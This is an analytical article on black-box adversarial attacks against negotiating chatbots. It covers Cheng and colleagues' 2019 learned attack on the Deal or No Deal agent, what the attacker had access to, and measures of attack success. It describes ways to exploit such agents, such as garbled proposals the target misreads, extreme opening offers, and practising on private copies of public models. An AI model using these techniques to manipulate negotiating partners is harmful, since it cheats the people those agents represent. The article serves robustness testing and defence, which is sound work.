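# Black-box adversarial attacks on negotiating chatbots and other dialogue agents

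## The bargaining game and the chatbots that play it

A black-box adversarial attack on a dialogue agent is an attempt to make a conversational program do badly by talking to it. The attacker sees the program's replies and the outcome of the conversation, but has no access to the program's inner workings. Negotiating chatbots are well suited to studying these attacks because a negotiation ends in a deal whose value to each side can be calculated. If a chatbot keeps getting bad deals with one partner but not with others, it has a weakness, whatever the cause.

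Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, built such hostile conversation partners and showed that these could exploit a well-known negotiation chatbot. To their knowledge, nobody had done this to an interactive dialogue system before; earlier attacks on language software had altered single inputs to programs that did not converse. The agent under attack, usually called the target, came from Facebook AI Research, where Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had devised both the chatbot and the game it plays.

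### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pile of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player also has a private list of how many points a book, a hat and a ball are worth to them. The two lists differ, but the whole pile is always worth 10 points to each player. Lewis and colleagues drew the values at random under two further constraints: every type of object is worth something to at least one player, and some objects are worth something to both. Because of the second constraint, the players can't both score 10.

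The players then take turns writing to each other in ordinary English, with no fixed list of offers to choose from. When one player signals that they have reached a deal, the conversation ends and each player separately enters who gets what. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the objects they receive; otherwise, both score 0. The players may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score 0. Nothing written during the conversation is binding, because the score depends only on the two entries at the end.

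Lewis and colleagues print a dialogue between a person and a version of their chatbot that illustrates the scoring. The pile holds three books, three hats and one ball. The human values each book at 2 points, each hat at 1 and the ball at 1, while the chatbot values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 1, so the whole pile is worth 10 points to each. The human opens by asking for the books and the hats. The chatbot later offers one book and the ball, and they settle on the human taking all the books and the chatbot taking everything else.

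| Division | Human's objects | Agent's objects | Human's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's opening demand | 3 books, 3 hats | 1 ball | 9 | 1 |
| Agent's counter-offer | 1 book, 1 ball | 2 books, 3 hats | 3 | 8 |
| Final deal | 3 books | 3 hats, 1 ball | 6 | 7 |
| Final deal with the shares swapped | 3 hats, 1 ball | 3 books | 4 | 3 |

The last row is there because Cheng and colleagues reprint this dialogue with the two results swapped. In their version, the human appears to take the hats and the ball for 7 points, and the agent the books for 6. Under the values in their table, that division would give the human 4 points and the agent 3. The error affects only an illustration, but it will confuse readers who try to learn the scoring from it.

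The rows also add up to different totals. The final deal gives the two players 13 points combined, the most this pile can produce, because the books go to the player who prefers books and the hats to the player who prefers hats. The swapped version gives them 7, the least it can produce. A player can therefore do badly either by conceding too much or by missing a trade that would have helped both. Human pairs did reasonably well in Lewis and colleagues' data, reaching agreement in 80.1% of dialogues and averaging 6.0 points. In 76.9% of the agreed deals, neither player could have gained points without the other losing some.

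### How the chatbot speaks and decides

The chatbot is a neural network, a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The network's structure is the arrangement of those steps, including which parts it has, how large each part is, and which parts feed into which others. Its weights are the numbers used in the multiplications and additions. Training sets the weights within a structure that a programmer chooses. Two chatbots with the same structure can bargain quite differently because their weights differ, as happens below.

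Cheng and colleagues describe the chatbot as two modules. The speaking module produces the conversation one word at a time. At each step, its inputs are the goal (six numbers giving the count and value of each type of object) and every word that either side has written so far. It computes a probability for each word in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next word at random according to those probabilities. In symbols, the word xₜ is drawn from p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, g; θ), where g is the goal and θ stands for the weights. The vocabulary includes two special markers, one that hands the turn to the other player and one that ends the conversation. Because the program draws each word at random, the same opening can lead to different conversations, and a single good or bad deal is weak evidence of how the chatbot performs in general.

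When the dialogue ends, the decision module uses the full dialogue and the goal to estimate the probability of each possible selection. It considers only divisions that give every object to exactly one player. Three books, three hats and one ball can be divided in 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 ways, few enough for the program to check them all. It then enters the most probable one.

"Most probable" here means most like what a person would have entered after such a conversation. The module never compares the points that different divisions would bring. If it misinterprets the conversation, it can enter a poor share for its own side even though the conversation allowed a better one, and no later step in the program would catch the mistake. Judging the chatbot's robustness therefore involves examining both the words it produces and how it interprets them.

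### From imitating people to playing for points

Lewis and colleagues trained the chatbot in two stages. For the first, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 15 cents per dialogue to play the game against each other, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. This produced 5,808 dialogues from 2,236 scenarios, each scenario consisting of one pile and its two lists of values. They held back 526 dialogues for testing. Each dialogue served as two examples, one from each player's side. Training adjusted the network's weights to give a higher probability to the words people had written and the selections they had made.

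The resulting chatbot, the supervised target in the 2019 study, writes fluent English but bargains weakly. Against people it averaged 4.7 points to their 5.8. Lewis and colleagues found it "overly willing to compromise". They suggest, plausibly, that this is because there are far fewer ways to word an acceptance than a counter-offer, so a program that favours probable sentences will lean towards accepting. When two copies talked to each other, 76% of their messages appeared word for word in the training data.

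The second stage used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward instead of by example. The program receives a score at the end of each attempt, and the training procedure changes the weights so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. Nobody has to know which actions were right, but the method needs a great many attempts and a score that a computer can calculate by itself. A negotiation between two programs meets both requirements because it can be repeated and scored automatically.

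Here an attempt is a whole negotiation, the actions are the chatbot's words, and the reward is the points it earns. The procedure compares each score with a running average of earlier scores, so only a better-than-usual deal counts as a success, and it gives more credit to words near the end of the dialogue. Lewis and colleagues used a copy of the supervised chatbot with fixed weights as the practice partner. When they let both sides change, the language drifted away from English. To limit the same drift in the learner, they followed every four reinforcement updates with one update on the human dialogues. This stage took 4,086 simulated conversations and produced the reinforcement-trained target.

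The reinforcement-trained chatbot scored 7.1 to the supervised chatbot's 4.2, where two supervised chatbots had scored 5.4 and 5.5. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt both versions from the published code and got nearly the same result (7.23 to 4.55). Against people, the reinforcement-trained version averaged 4.3 points to their 5.0. This was a narrower deficit than the supervised version's, but a lower score than its 4.7. The reinforcement-trained version scored slightly higher in the deals it closed, but agreement fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their score-driven chatbots tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The supervised chatbot gave in to this, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Much of what reinforcement training taught was therefore how to beat the supervised chatbot.

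They also tried a version that looks ahead. Before each turn it drafts ten possible messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the message with the best expected score. Combined with reinforcement learning, this beat the supervised chatbot by 8.3 to 4.2 and narrowly beat people by 4.6 to 4.2, although only 57.2% of its dialogues with people ended in agreement. The example with the three books comes from this version, as does a dialogue in which only the hats had any value to the chatbot. It first asked for the hats and the books, then "conceded" the books, a manoeuvre nobody had programmed, and finished with 10 points to the person's 6. Cheng and colleagues attacked the two versions without look-ahead.

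### Haggling over a price

Researchers now mostly test negotiation on large language models, the networks trained on vast amounts of text that power today's chatbots, and they tend to use a simpler game. A buyer and a seller negotiate only the price of one item. Each has a reservation price, which is normally private. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. The surplus is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, and a deal at any price in between divides that surplus between the two.

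*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) illustrates this with a kilogram of rice. The buyer could get it elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1.00, so these are their reservation prices and the surplus is $1.00. The buyer's gain is $2.00 minus the price, and the seller's gain is the price minus $1.00. At $1.50 each side gains 50 cents, and at $1.80 the buyer gains 20 cents and the seller 80. With no deal both gain nothing, so at $2.20 the buyer would be 20 cents worse off than with no deal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another test for language models, scores its buyers by the same rule.

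The details vary by study. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, both sides name a price at the same time, for up to six rounds, and trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price meets or exceeds the seller's. Bergemann and colleagues have the two sides take turns. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They express the buyer's result as a share of the surplus, so that results for a bag of rice and an expensive appliance can be compared. Buying the rice at $1.20 would count as 0.8.

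The price game differs from the item game in two ways that matter when comparing attacks across them. First, the gains from any deal add up to the same surplus, so the players can't find trades that increase the total, and every cent one side wins comes from the other. Second, making a deal can be a mistake, whereas in the item game some division always gives both players points. Bergemann and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, include cases in which the seller's limit is above the buyer's, and the sensible outcome is to walk away.

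The other difference is how a deal is made. Bergemann and colleagues point out that in free conversation it is often unclear whether a price is a firm offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Their agents therefore send formal offers through a separate channel from the chat, and a deal exists only when one side formally accepts a stated figure. Liu and colleagues likewise require an explicit action with every message. Neither system needs a decision module to work out afterwards what the parties agreed, so one of the 2017 chatbot's two weak points has no direct counterpart here. However, the chat still feeds into the agents' decisions about what to offer and accept, so those decisions remain open to influence.

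### Negotiating agents in business

Companies have begun to use software for real negotiations, mainly with suppliers. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale. These negotiations cover more than price. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports, citing Pactum's own website, that Walmart has used the company's agents to extend payment terms, the time it has to pay, across thousands of suppliers. In a press release, Pactum (2026) names the drug maker AstraZeneca as a customer and says that more than 50 large enterprises rely on its agents, which negotiate autonomously within preset limits. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and Modern Retail adds that some of the firms selling such tools have only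 recently begun working with American retailers.

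## What an attacker without access to the model still needs

A black-box attacker has no access to the target's inner workings. Researchers differ over what the attacker is allowed to have, and a developer can't interpret a successful attack without knowing what the attacker had.

In Cheng and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker does not know the target but can query it and obtain its final decision. A query is a whole negotiation, and the final decision is the division that the target enters at the end. In their white-box setting, the attacker can read every part of the target, including the weights of both modules. Their learned attack uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker on the outcomes of its dialogues with the target, and they say it requires no knowledge of the target's structure or weights.

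The definition mentions the target's choice but leaves open what else the attacker has access to. The target's word probabilities would show how close it came to accepting an offer it refused. Its training data would show which kinds of message people tended to answer with "deal". An attacker familiar with the training method could build a similar chatbot and practise on that. The attack also depends on how many dialogues the attacker may hold, and on whether each one reveals only the target's choice, or also the points that choice earned, or even the private values behind those points.

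Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Chat as Expected*, used the term "black box" more loosely. They trained a program to find sentences that would make a chatbot reply with a chosen word, and they call it "unreasonable" to assume access to the chatbot's structure and parameters. Yet their basic reward for this task is the probability that the chatbot assigns to the chosen word, minus the highest probability it assigns to any other word, at the most favourable point in the reply. Calculating that reward requires the chatbot's internal probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. In a second task, they wanted a reply close in meaning to a chosen sentence, and the reward could be calculated from the text of the reply alone.

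### Definitions from attacks on game-playing programs

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made small changes to the screen images that an Atari-playing program received, so that it chose bad moves. For the white-box attack, they calculated these changes from the target's own weights. For the black-box attack, they trained another program on the same game, calculated the changes from that program's weights, and applied them to the target.

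Huang and colleagues tested two degrees of black-box access. In one, the attacker lacks the target's weights but knows its structure, its training method and the simulator in which it learned. In the other, the attacker doesn't know the training method either. Both are looser than the 2019 definition in that the attacker knows the target's structure. The attacks did less damage the less the attacker knew, although even the weaker black-box version lowered scores significantly in most games. A result obtained with more access may therefore overstate what an attacker with less could do.

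*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) restricts the attacker much more. The attacker knows nothing about the target or its training and can't query the target or use the simulator. It records what the target observes and does during play, and trains a network on these records to predict the target's next moves. The predictions were over 80% accurate on three games. The attacker uses this network to work out how to alter the target's input.

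Zhao and colleagues compare their assumptions in a table with those of earlier studies, including one by Behzadan and Munir and one by Lin and colleagues. The table below follows theirs and adds a last row applying the same criteria to the 2019 negotiation attack. "Yes" means the attacker has access to the item.

| Attack | Weights | Structure | Training method | Training environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
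| Huang and colleagues, first version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, second version | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Behzadan and Munir | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, learned attack | No | No | No | Yes |

The row for Behzadan and Munir is doubtful because Zhao and colleagues write elsewhere in the same paper that the two let the attacker periodically sample the target's parameters and architecture, which contradicts the row's first two entries. The last row lists what the learned attack requires by design. It probably had more in practice, as the next part explains.

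These four columns also leave out what the attacker can do. Zhao and colleagues' attacker knows very little, but it can alter what the target perceives. A negotiating partner can add messages to the conversation, but it can't change the target's list of values or rewrite what either side has already written. Cheng and colleagues' attacker can, however, start as many dialogues as it likes and learn how each one ended, so neither attack is stricter in every respect.

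Zhao and colleagues found that their calculated changes often lowered the target's score only slightly more than random noise did. They say the same of earlier researchers' results. An attacker's information may therefore contribute little even when the attack succeeds, and researchers can tell only by comparing it with an attack that doesn't use that information.

### What the 2019 attacker received

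The learned attack's reward is the attacker's score minus the target's, called the advantage. The attacker can calculate its own score from its own values, but it needs the target's private values to calculate the target's score.

An attacker who sees only how the items were divided can't calculate its advantage over the target. In one dialogue that Cheng and colleagues print, the pile held one book, four hats and one ball. The target, the reinforcement-trained chatbot, got only the book, which was worth 2 points to it. The attacker got everything else, worth 9 points to it, so its advantage was 7. Under the rules of the game, however, the book could have been worth anything from 0 to 10 points to the target, so the advantage could have been anything from 9 to −1.

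The missing numbers are readily available in a simulation. Facebook AI Research's *end-to-end-negotiator*, the code released with the 2017 chatbot, stores the partner's values with every training example and prints both players' points after a simulated negotiation. Hugging Face's *deal_or_no_dialog*, a public copy of the dataset, also has a field for the partner's values. Cheng and colleagues worked from the same code, so they could easily calculate the target's score, which a stranger practising on a deployed agent could not do.

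The attacker needs this score only during training. After that, its speaking module works from its own goal and the conversation so far, as the target's does. Someone who obtained a trained attacker could use it without knowing the target's values, but would need those values to train one with this reward.

#### The complement rule

Cheng and colleagues also gave their attacker an advantage that lasts beyond training. In the original game, both players get nothing if their entries conflict. In the 2019 attacks, the attacker always selects everything the target has not claimed, so it must have the target's selection before making its own. It needs no decision module, and its selection can never conflict with the target's.

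In ordinary play, the reinforcement-trained chatbot reached agreement with the supervised target in 89.57% of dialogues and with a reinforcement-trained target in 76.36%. Under the complement rule, every attack reached agreement in 100% of dialogues.

The complement rule can also change who wins a dialogue. In the example with the four hats, the attacker's last proposal was garbled, but it most naturally meant that the attacker would take the book and the target would get the rest. The target agreed but then selected the book for itself, which Cheng and colleagues describe as inconsistent with the dialogue. If the attacker had entered the division it seemed to be proposing, both players would have claimed the book and scored 0. Under the complement rule, the attacker won 9–2.

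An attacker could in principle get the same result under the original rules by guessing that the target would misread the proposal and entering the hats and the ball for itself. With enough practice it might guess well, but it would need some way of making the guess, and every wrong guess would lose it the whole deal. Attack scores under the complement rule are those of an attacker that always guesses right. Cheng and colleagues report no attack results without the rule, so it is unknown how much the rule helps the attacker.

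How artificial the rule is depends on how a real agent closes deals. If the agent draws up the contract and the other side signs it, the other side sees the agent's decision before committing, much as in the 2019 attacks. The rule doesn't help an attacker in price games that end when one side formally accepts a stated figure.

#### The attacker's starting point

Cheng and colleagues write that they trained the attacker for four epochs (passes over all the scenarios). They don't say what weights its speaking module started with, so the attacker might have begun as a copy of the target.

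Indirect evidence suggests that Cheng and colleagues' attacker started as a copy of the supervised chatbot, or nearly so. They present their method as the reinforcement learning procedure of Lewis and colleagues with a different reward, and their learning rate, limit on the size of each update and discount for earlier words match those that Lewis and colleagues report. Facebook AI Research's example command for this procedure loads both negotiators from a single file, which holds the supervised chatbot, and runs for four epochs. A network that started from random weights could hardly have learned English from scores alone in so little training. Cheng and colleagues could have prepared a separate language model for their attacker, but they mention none.

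If the attack followed the standard procedure, the attacker would have started as an exact copy of the supervised target. Against the reinforcement-trained target, it would have started as a copy of the chatbot that target was developed from. Regular updates on the human dialogues would also have kept training the attacker on the target's own training data.

Starting from a duplicate of the target would give the attacker a head start, though the attack would still be black-box because no step calculates anything from the target's weights. The duplicate shares the target's vocabulary and stock phrases, and it already writes the kind of sentence the target can process. Liu, Derr and colleagues avoided most of this overlap by preparing their attacker on a different collection of Twitter conversations from the one used to train their target. Repeating the 2019 experiment with an unrelated starting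 model would show how much the duplicate helped.

#### The number of dialogues

The 2019 definition sets no limit on queries, and Cheng and colleagues don't give a total. If "all scenarios" means the 2,236 in the human data, and the attacker played each one once in each of the four epochs, training took 8,944 negotiations. The real figure may differ but is probably in the thousands. Liu, Derr and colleagues used more queries. For their second task, they sent the chatbot 200,000 messages to collect its replies before training began. For the first, their published settings allow up to 125 trial sentences per round and up to 50 rounds for each word.

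The table below compares the definition with the attack that Cheng and colleagues ran and with the situation of a stranger talking to a deployed agent.

| Item | 2019 definition | 2019 learned attack | Stranger facing a deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Not read during the attack, but the starting weights were probably related | Withheld, unless the model is public |
| Structure | Withheld | Not required, but probably identical | Usually withheld |
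| Word probabilities | Not mentioned | Not used | Usually withheld |
| Training data | Not mentioned | Probably shared | Usually unknown |
| Training method | Not mentioned | Not required, but probably similar | Usually unknown |
| Number of dialogues | No limit | Probably thousands | Limited by the service and by cost |
| Final decision | Available | Available before the attacker selects | Available, sometimes only after both sides are committed |
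| Target's score | Not mentioned | Used in every reward | Unknown |
| Target's private values | Not mentioned | Needed to calculate the target's score | Unknown |

### Cases that strain the definition

An attacker rewarded only for its own score does not need the target's values, so an outsider could calculate the reward. Lewis and colleagues had already rewarded their chatbot this way in its second training stage, without the complement rule, so in these respects it had less help than the 2019 attacker. They wanted to build a better negotiator, not to attack anything, but the access would have been the same for either purpose.

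An attacker that pursues only its own gain does not always harm the target, because in the item game it may find a trade that benefits both sides. In the price game, a better price for the attacker is always worse for the target, and the attacker does not need to know the target's reservation price to get it.

Anyone can download the weights of a public model, but an attacker may still choose to use only conversations with a target built on one. It seems best to classify an attack by what it uses and to describe separately what a real attacker could obtain, so a learned attack that uses only conversations with a public model is still a black-box attack. A developer should not rely on the secrecy of its instructions and price limits, because an attacker who guesses which public model the agent runs on can practise on a private copy and approach the real agent only once. Whether this practice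 helps depends on how closely the copy resembles the deployed agent.

Practising on a private copy would also let an attacker train a learned attack without holding thousands of conversations with a live service. A service can limit how often one partner negotiates, and thousands of odd dialogues from one account would stand out in any records it keeps. In business, a practice negotiation may also end in a binding contract. An attack that needs 9,000 dialogues may be impossible under these conditions even though it fully satisfies the 2019 definition. Zhao and colleagues' passive attacker would not exceed any query limit, but it would need to observe the agent negotiating with other people, and companies have little reason to publish those conversations.

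The last difficulty is that the company may change the target during the attack. Zhao and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the target has finished training and no longer explores new moves. If the company replaces the target halfway through, the attacker has the same access as before, but some of what it has learned is about the old version. Its average score over the whole period then doesn't show how well it does against either version, so it makes sense to measure it against each one separately.

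If the target keeps learning from its conversations with the attacker, the attacker's messages become part of its training data and may change how it behaves towards everyone else. Huang and colleagues distinguish tampering with training data from manipulating the inputs of a finished system. An evaluation of a fixed target covers only input manipulation.

### Are black-box results the realistic ones?

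Researchers often defend black-box attacks as more realistic, on the premise that outsiders can't read the systems they attack. Huang and colleagues observe that in practice an attacker often lacks complete access to the target's network, and Liu, Derr and colleagues consider a black-box setting more realistic for this reason. The premise is reasonable if an agent's model is secret, but weaker if the agent is built on a public model.

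The argument also depends on outsiders being able to talk to the system and see the results. This is almost certainly true of a negotiating agent, since its job is to negotiate with outsiders. Liu, Derr and colleagues describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down shortly after release because of its racist and obscene messages. People online had tried many kinds of inputs until they found some that produced such messages. Nothing in this account suggests that they had access to anything beyond the conversation.

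These two premises imply that outsiders could carry out an attack that relies only on conversations and their outcomes. However, an experiment measures the danger from outsiders only if its attacker relied on nothing else. The attacker in the 2019 learned attack also received the target's exact score after every practice dialogue and the target's selection before making its own. It could practise thousands of times at no risk, and it probably started as a model closely related to the target. An outsider would have little or none of this, so the 2019 scores are not an estimate of what an outsider would achieve.

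Cheng and colleagues justify the complement rule by saying that they aim to test the target's robustness and want agents to undergo strong attacks before deployment. A developer testing its own agent has the private values, the selections and as many simulated dialogues as it can run. Cheng and colleagues also define robustness as the target's worst-case performance against any feasible partner. A well-informed attacker should help to reveal that worst case, because it is likely to find weaknesses that a poorly informed one would miss. A stranger could also send the messages it finds, since they are ordinary text.

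This is a good answer for anything the attacker used only during training, but it is less convincing for the complement rule, which applies in every dialogue counted in the results. Under the original rules, no partner could always know the target's selection in advance, and the worst case such a partner produces may be worse than any real one.

A developer who has the model's weights has good reason to run white-box attacks as well, because Cheng and colleagues' strongest ones did more damage than their learned attack. The learned attack is more useful to a company that rents a language model from a provider and builds a negotiator on it. That company knows the agent's private limits and sees the outcome of every test, but can't inspect the model.

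To estimate what an outside attacker could do, the same company would have to run a second, more restrictive test. The attacker would start from an unrelated model, receive only its own result as a reward, and have no more practice dialogues than a real counterparty could. It would score zero if the two sides' final entries conflicted.

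## When a bad deal counts as a successful attack

A negotiating agent may get a bad deal because its partner bargained hard, or because the partner found a fault in the program. The final scores can be identical. Whether a bad deal counts as a successful attack depends on how the tester defines an attacker and measures success, and on whether losses to honest bargaining count.

### Attacking with a whole conversation

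An adversarial example is an input designed to make a program err. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, made such inputs for a technical-support chatbot by altering recorded messages, for instance by swapping neighbouring words or negating the main verb. They could prepare every altered message in advance because the preceding conversation was already recorded.

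An adversarial agent is a conversation partner built to make the target do badly over a whole dialogue. Cheng and colleagues point out that each of its messages depends on the target's last reply. The attacker can therefore prepare an opening line or a stock of closing lines, but not its whole side of the conversation. Cheng and colleagues tried reusing sentences that had ended earlier dialogues well, but this worked poorly, which they attribute to differences in the item values and in what the two sides had already said. An attacker can instead prepare a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next message based on the conversation so far.

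In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied the same kind of attacker in simulated robot contests. The attacker controlled one robot and could affect what the other perceived only by moving. In one contest, a runner had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the games without ever standing up, while a normally trained blocker won 47%. When the researchers hid the adversarial blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning almost entirely through the effect of its posture on the runner's program, rather than by getting in the way.

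### Why a test can only overestimate robustness

Cheng and colleagues define a target's worst-case robustness as its lowest average score against any feasible partner. A test covers only some of these partners, so the lowest average observed is an upper bound on robustness, apart from sampling error. A target that averages 5 points against the best attacker tested might average 2 against one that nobody has built.

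In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how far such tests can fall short by attacking poker bots so simple that their largest possible loss was known exactly. Against a bot that always matches the current bet, a learned opponent caused 69% of that loss and an older search method caused 99%. Against a bot that acts at random, the learned opponent caused 99% and the older method 65%. Neither method was reliably better, so it is worth running several kinds of attack and keeping the lowest score.

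The definition also depends heavily on which partners count as "feasible". Under the original rules of the item game, any partner can refuse every deal and leave the target with 0. If such partners are feasible, every target has a robustness of 0, however well it negotiates. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by guaranteeing agreement and by rewarding the attacker for its advantage, which is 0 when both sides get nothing.

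Worst cases can also be too crude for comparing agents. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same worst case as a program that always resigns. They suggest also comparing how much training an attacker needs to beat each agent.

### Four measures of success

Researchers mostly report the following measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Treatment of a failed negotiation |
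|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Attacker's score minus target's score, averaged over dialogues | Counts as 0 |
| Positive advantage rate | Share of dialogues in which the attacker scores higher | Not a win for the attacker |
| Agreement rate | Share of dialogues that end in a valid deal | Lowers the rate |
| Share of surplus | One side's gain divided by the surplus, averaged over negotiations where a deal was possible | Counts as 0 |

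The advantage doesn't show how much each side earned. In the example with three books, three hats and one ball, suppose the attacker has the human's values. The agreed deal gives the attacker 6 points and the target 7, an advantage of −1. The wasteful deal with the shares swapped gives the attacker 4 points and the target 3, an advantage of +1. An attacker trained on the advantage would prefer the second deal, although it would earn 2 fewer points.

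Failed negotiations also bring the advantage closer to 0. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, people outscored the reinforcement-trained chatbot by 1.1 points in the deals they closed (7.5 to 6.4), but by only 0.7 over all dialogues, because nearly a third of the negotiations failed.

The positive advantage rate ignores margins, so a 7–6 result counts as much as 10–0. The agreement rate ignores the terms of the deal. In *TERMS-Bench*, the model Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals but won 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and won 69%. A high agreement rate is a fault when no price suits both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, therefore uses separate measures for how often agents agree and how reliably they avoid contracts that leave them worse off than no deal.

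The share of surplus is the agreement rate multiplied by the average share in the deals that close. An agent can reach 40% by closing every deal at 40% or by closing half of them at 80%. This trade-off appears in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where the agents that won the most surplus per deal were also the ones that occasionally held out until the talks collapsed. The benchmark counts deals beyond an agent's limit as negative, which is sensible but can distort an average. Paying 20 cents over the limit scores −0.2 when the surplus is $1.00 and −2 when it is 10 cents.

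### An attacker that usually won but lost on average

Two of these measures can give opposite results for the same attack. After Cheng and colleagues trained the target against the learned attack, the attacker still scored higher in 62.61% of dialogues. But it averaged 5.71 points to the target's 7.51, an advantage of −1.80. Every dialogue ended in agreement, so failed negotiations can't explain the mismatch.

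Let w be the attacker's average margin in the dialogues it won, and L its average shortfall in the other 37.39%, counting ties as 0. Then

0.6261w − 0.3739L = −1.80, so L = 4.81 + 1.67w.

Scores are whole numbers, so a win is worth at least 1 point and L must be at least 6.5. No shortfall can exceed 10, so w is at most about 3.1. On average, then, the attacker's wins were small and its losses very large.

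The table below compares this with another attack on the same target. Cheng and colleagues' preemptive attack uses the target's weights to write a sentence that should make the target lower its demand. It had nearly the same advantage (−1.77) but won only 34.39% of dialogues.

| If the average win was | Average shortfall otherwise, learned attack | Average shortfall otherwise, preemptive attack |
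|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 points | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 points | 9.8 | 4.3 |

An average shortfall of 6.5 or more means the target often took nearly everything it valued. The complement rule may be responsible, since it gives full credit even for a greedy selection. Cheng and colleagues print no dialogues from this test, so this is only a guess, and the win rate could also be a misprint.

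If the figures are right, the attack succeeded when measured by the positive advantage rate, but failed when measured by the advantage or by the target's own score, which the definition of robustness refers to. The target averaged only 6.64 against the ordinary reinforcement-trained chatbot, partly because about 8% of those negotiations failed. The averages are the better guide for a company that negotiates thousands of similar contracts, since occasional large gains can outweigh many small losses.

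### Was the target outbargained?

It can be hard to say why a target lost, as in the dialogue over one book, four hats and one ball, which the attacker won 9–2. The attacker values the book at 1 point, each hat at 1 and the ball at 5. The target values them at 2, 1 and 4. After each side has asked for hats and balls, the attacker writes "take book you get rest". The target answers "deal" and then enters only the book for itself.

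The sentence has two plausible readings. If the attacker means that it will take the book, the target gets the hats and the ball, worth 8 points to the target, and the attacker gets 1 point. If "take book" is an instruction to the target, the target also gets everything else ("you get rest") and wins 10–0. The target was right to accept under either reading. It lost because its decision module entered a division that matched neither.

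If the target had been outbargained, it would have understood that it was getting only the book and accepted anyway, perhaps because it was too willing to compromise.

A person in the target's place would probably have accepted too, or asked what the sentence meant, and then claimed the hats and the ball. Under the complement rule, that claim would have earned 8 points. If the attacker had plainly offered only the book, many people would have refused, judging by how often Lewis and colleagues' participants walked away from stubborn chatbots. But nobody has tested the 2019 attacker on people. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of its wins came from misread sentences, and one printed example isn't enough to tell.

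Hard bargaining can do as much damage without the chatbot misunderstanding anything. In Liu and colleagues' price game, a buyer run by GPT-5.4 earned a reward of 0.380 against a seller that begged for a higher price, but about 0 against a seller told to refuse nearly all offers.

Some losses fall between the two. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that language models could accurately work out what their partner valued but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get better terms. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. An attacker could exploit this with an extreme opening offer, and a check for misreading wouldn't detect the attack.

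### Tests for telling a flaw from a hard bargain

The most direct test is whether the deal matches what the two sides said, and in the "take book" dialogue it doesn't. To apply the test, someone who hasn't seen the result can read the conversation and write down the division it implies, and the developer can compare that with the division the target selected.

Niu and Bansal's method can then show which words the target is ignoring. They paired edits that should leave a reply unchanged with edits that should change it. Negating the main verb should have made their chatbot's original answers wrong, but its score for using the right technical verbs barely changed (5.94 to 6.06). A developer could give the negotiating target one sentence in which the attacker takes the book and another in which the target takes it. If the target claims the book both times, it is ignoring who gets what.

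Another test is whether the target accepted a deal past its own limit, which a rational player never does because refusing is always better. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two players divide 100 units and each has a cost of 30, so their gains from any deal add up to 40. An attacker that gains more than 40 must therefore have left the target with a loss. The attacker's average gain was above 40 against five of the six language models tested.

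A deal that fails this test is clear evidence of a flaw, but the test misses many flaws. A target passes even if it gives away the whole surplus and stops exactly at its limit. In the item game every deal passes, because no score is below 0. The 2 points in the "take book" dialogue were better than nothing, and a rational player might have accepted them if nothing more had been available. To judge that deal, the developer has to check whether the target had a better option at that moment, and it did.

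*TERMS-Bench* also suggests that respecting a limit and bargaining well are separate abilities. GLM-5.1 bargained firmly when a deal was possible but sometimes broke its limit when no deal was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro conceded quickly but kept to its limit.

A developer can also keep the partner's bargaining rules the same and vary only the wording. The simulated partner in *TERMS-Bench* chooses its price before its tone, so the tone never changes the offer. All 13 language models won 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less of the surplus when the tone revealed the partner's attitude, even though this information should have helped them. The researchers conclude that a warm tone led the models to concede too much, and that the loss reflects a weakness in how they handle language rather than tougher offers.

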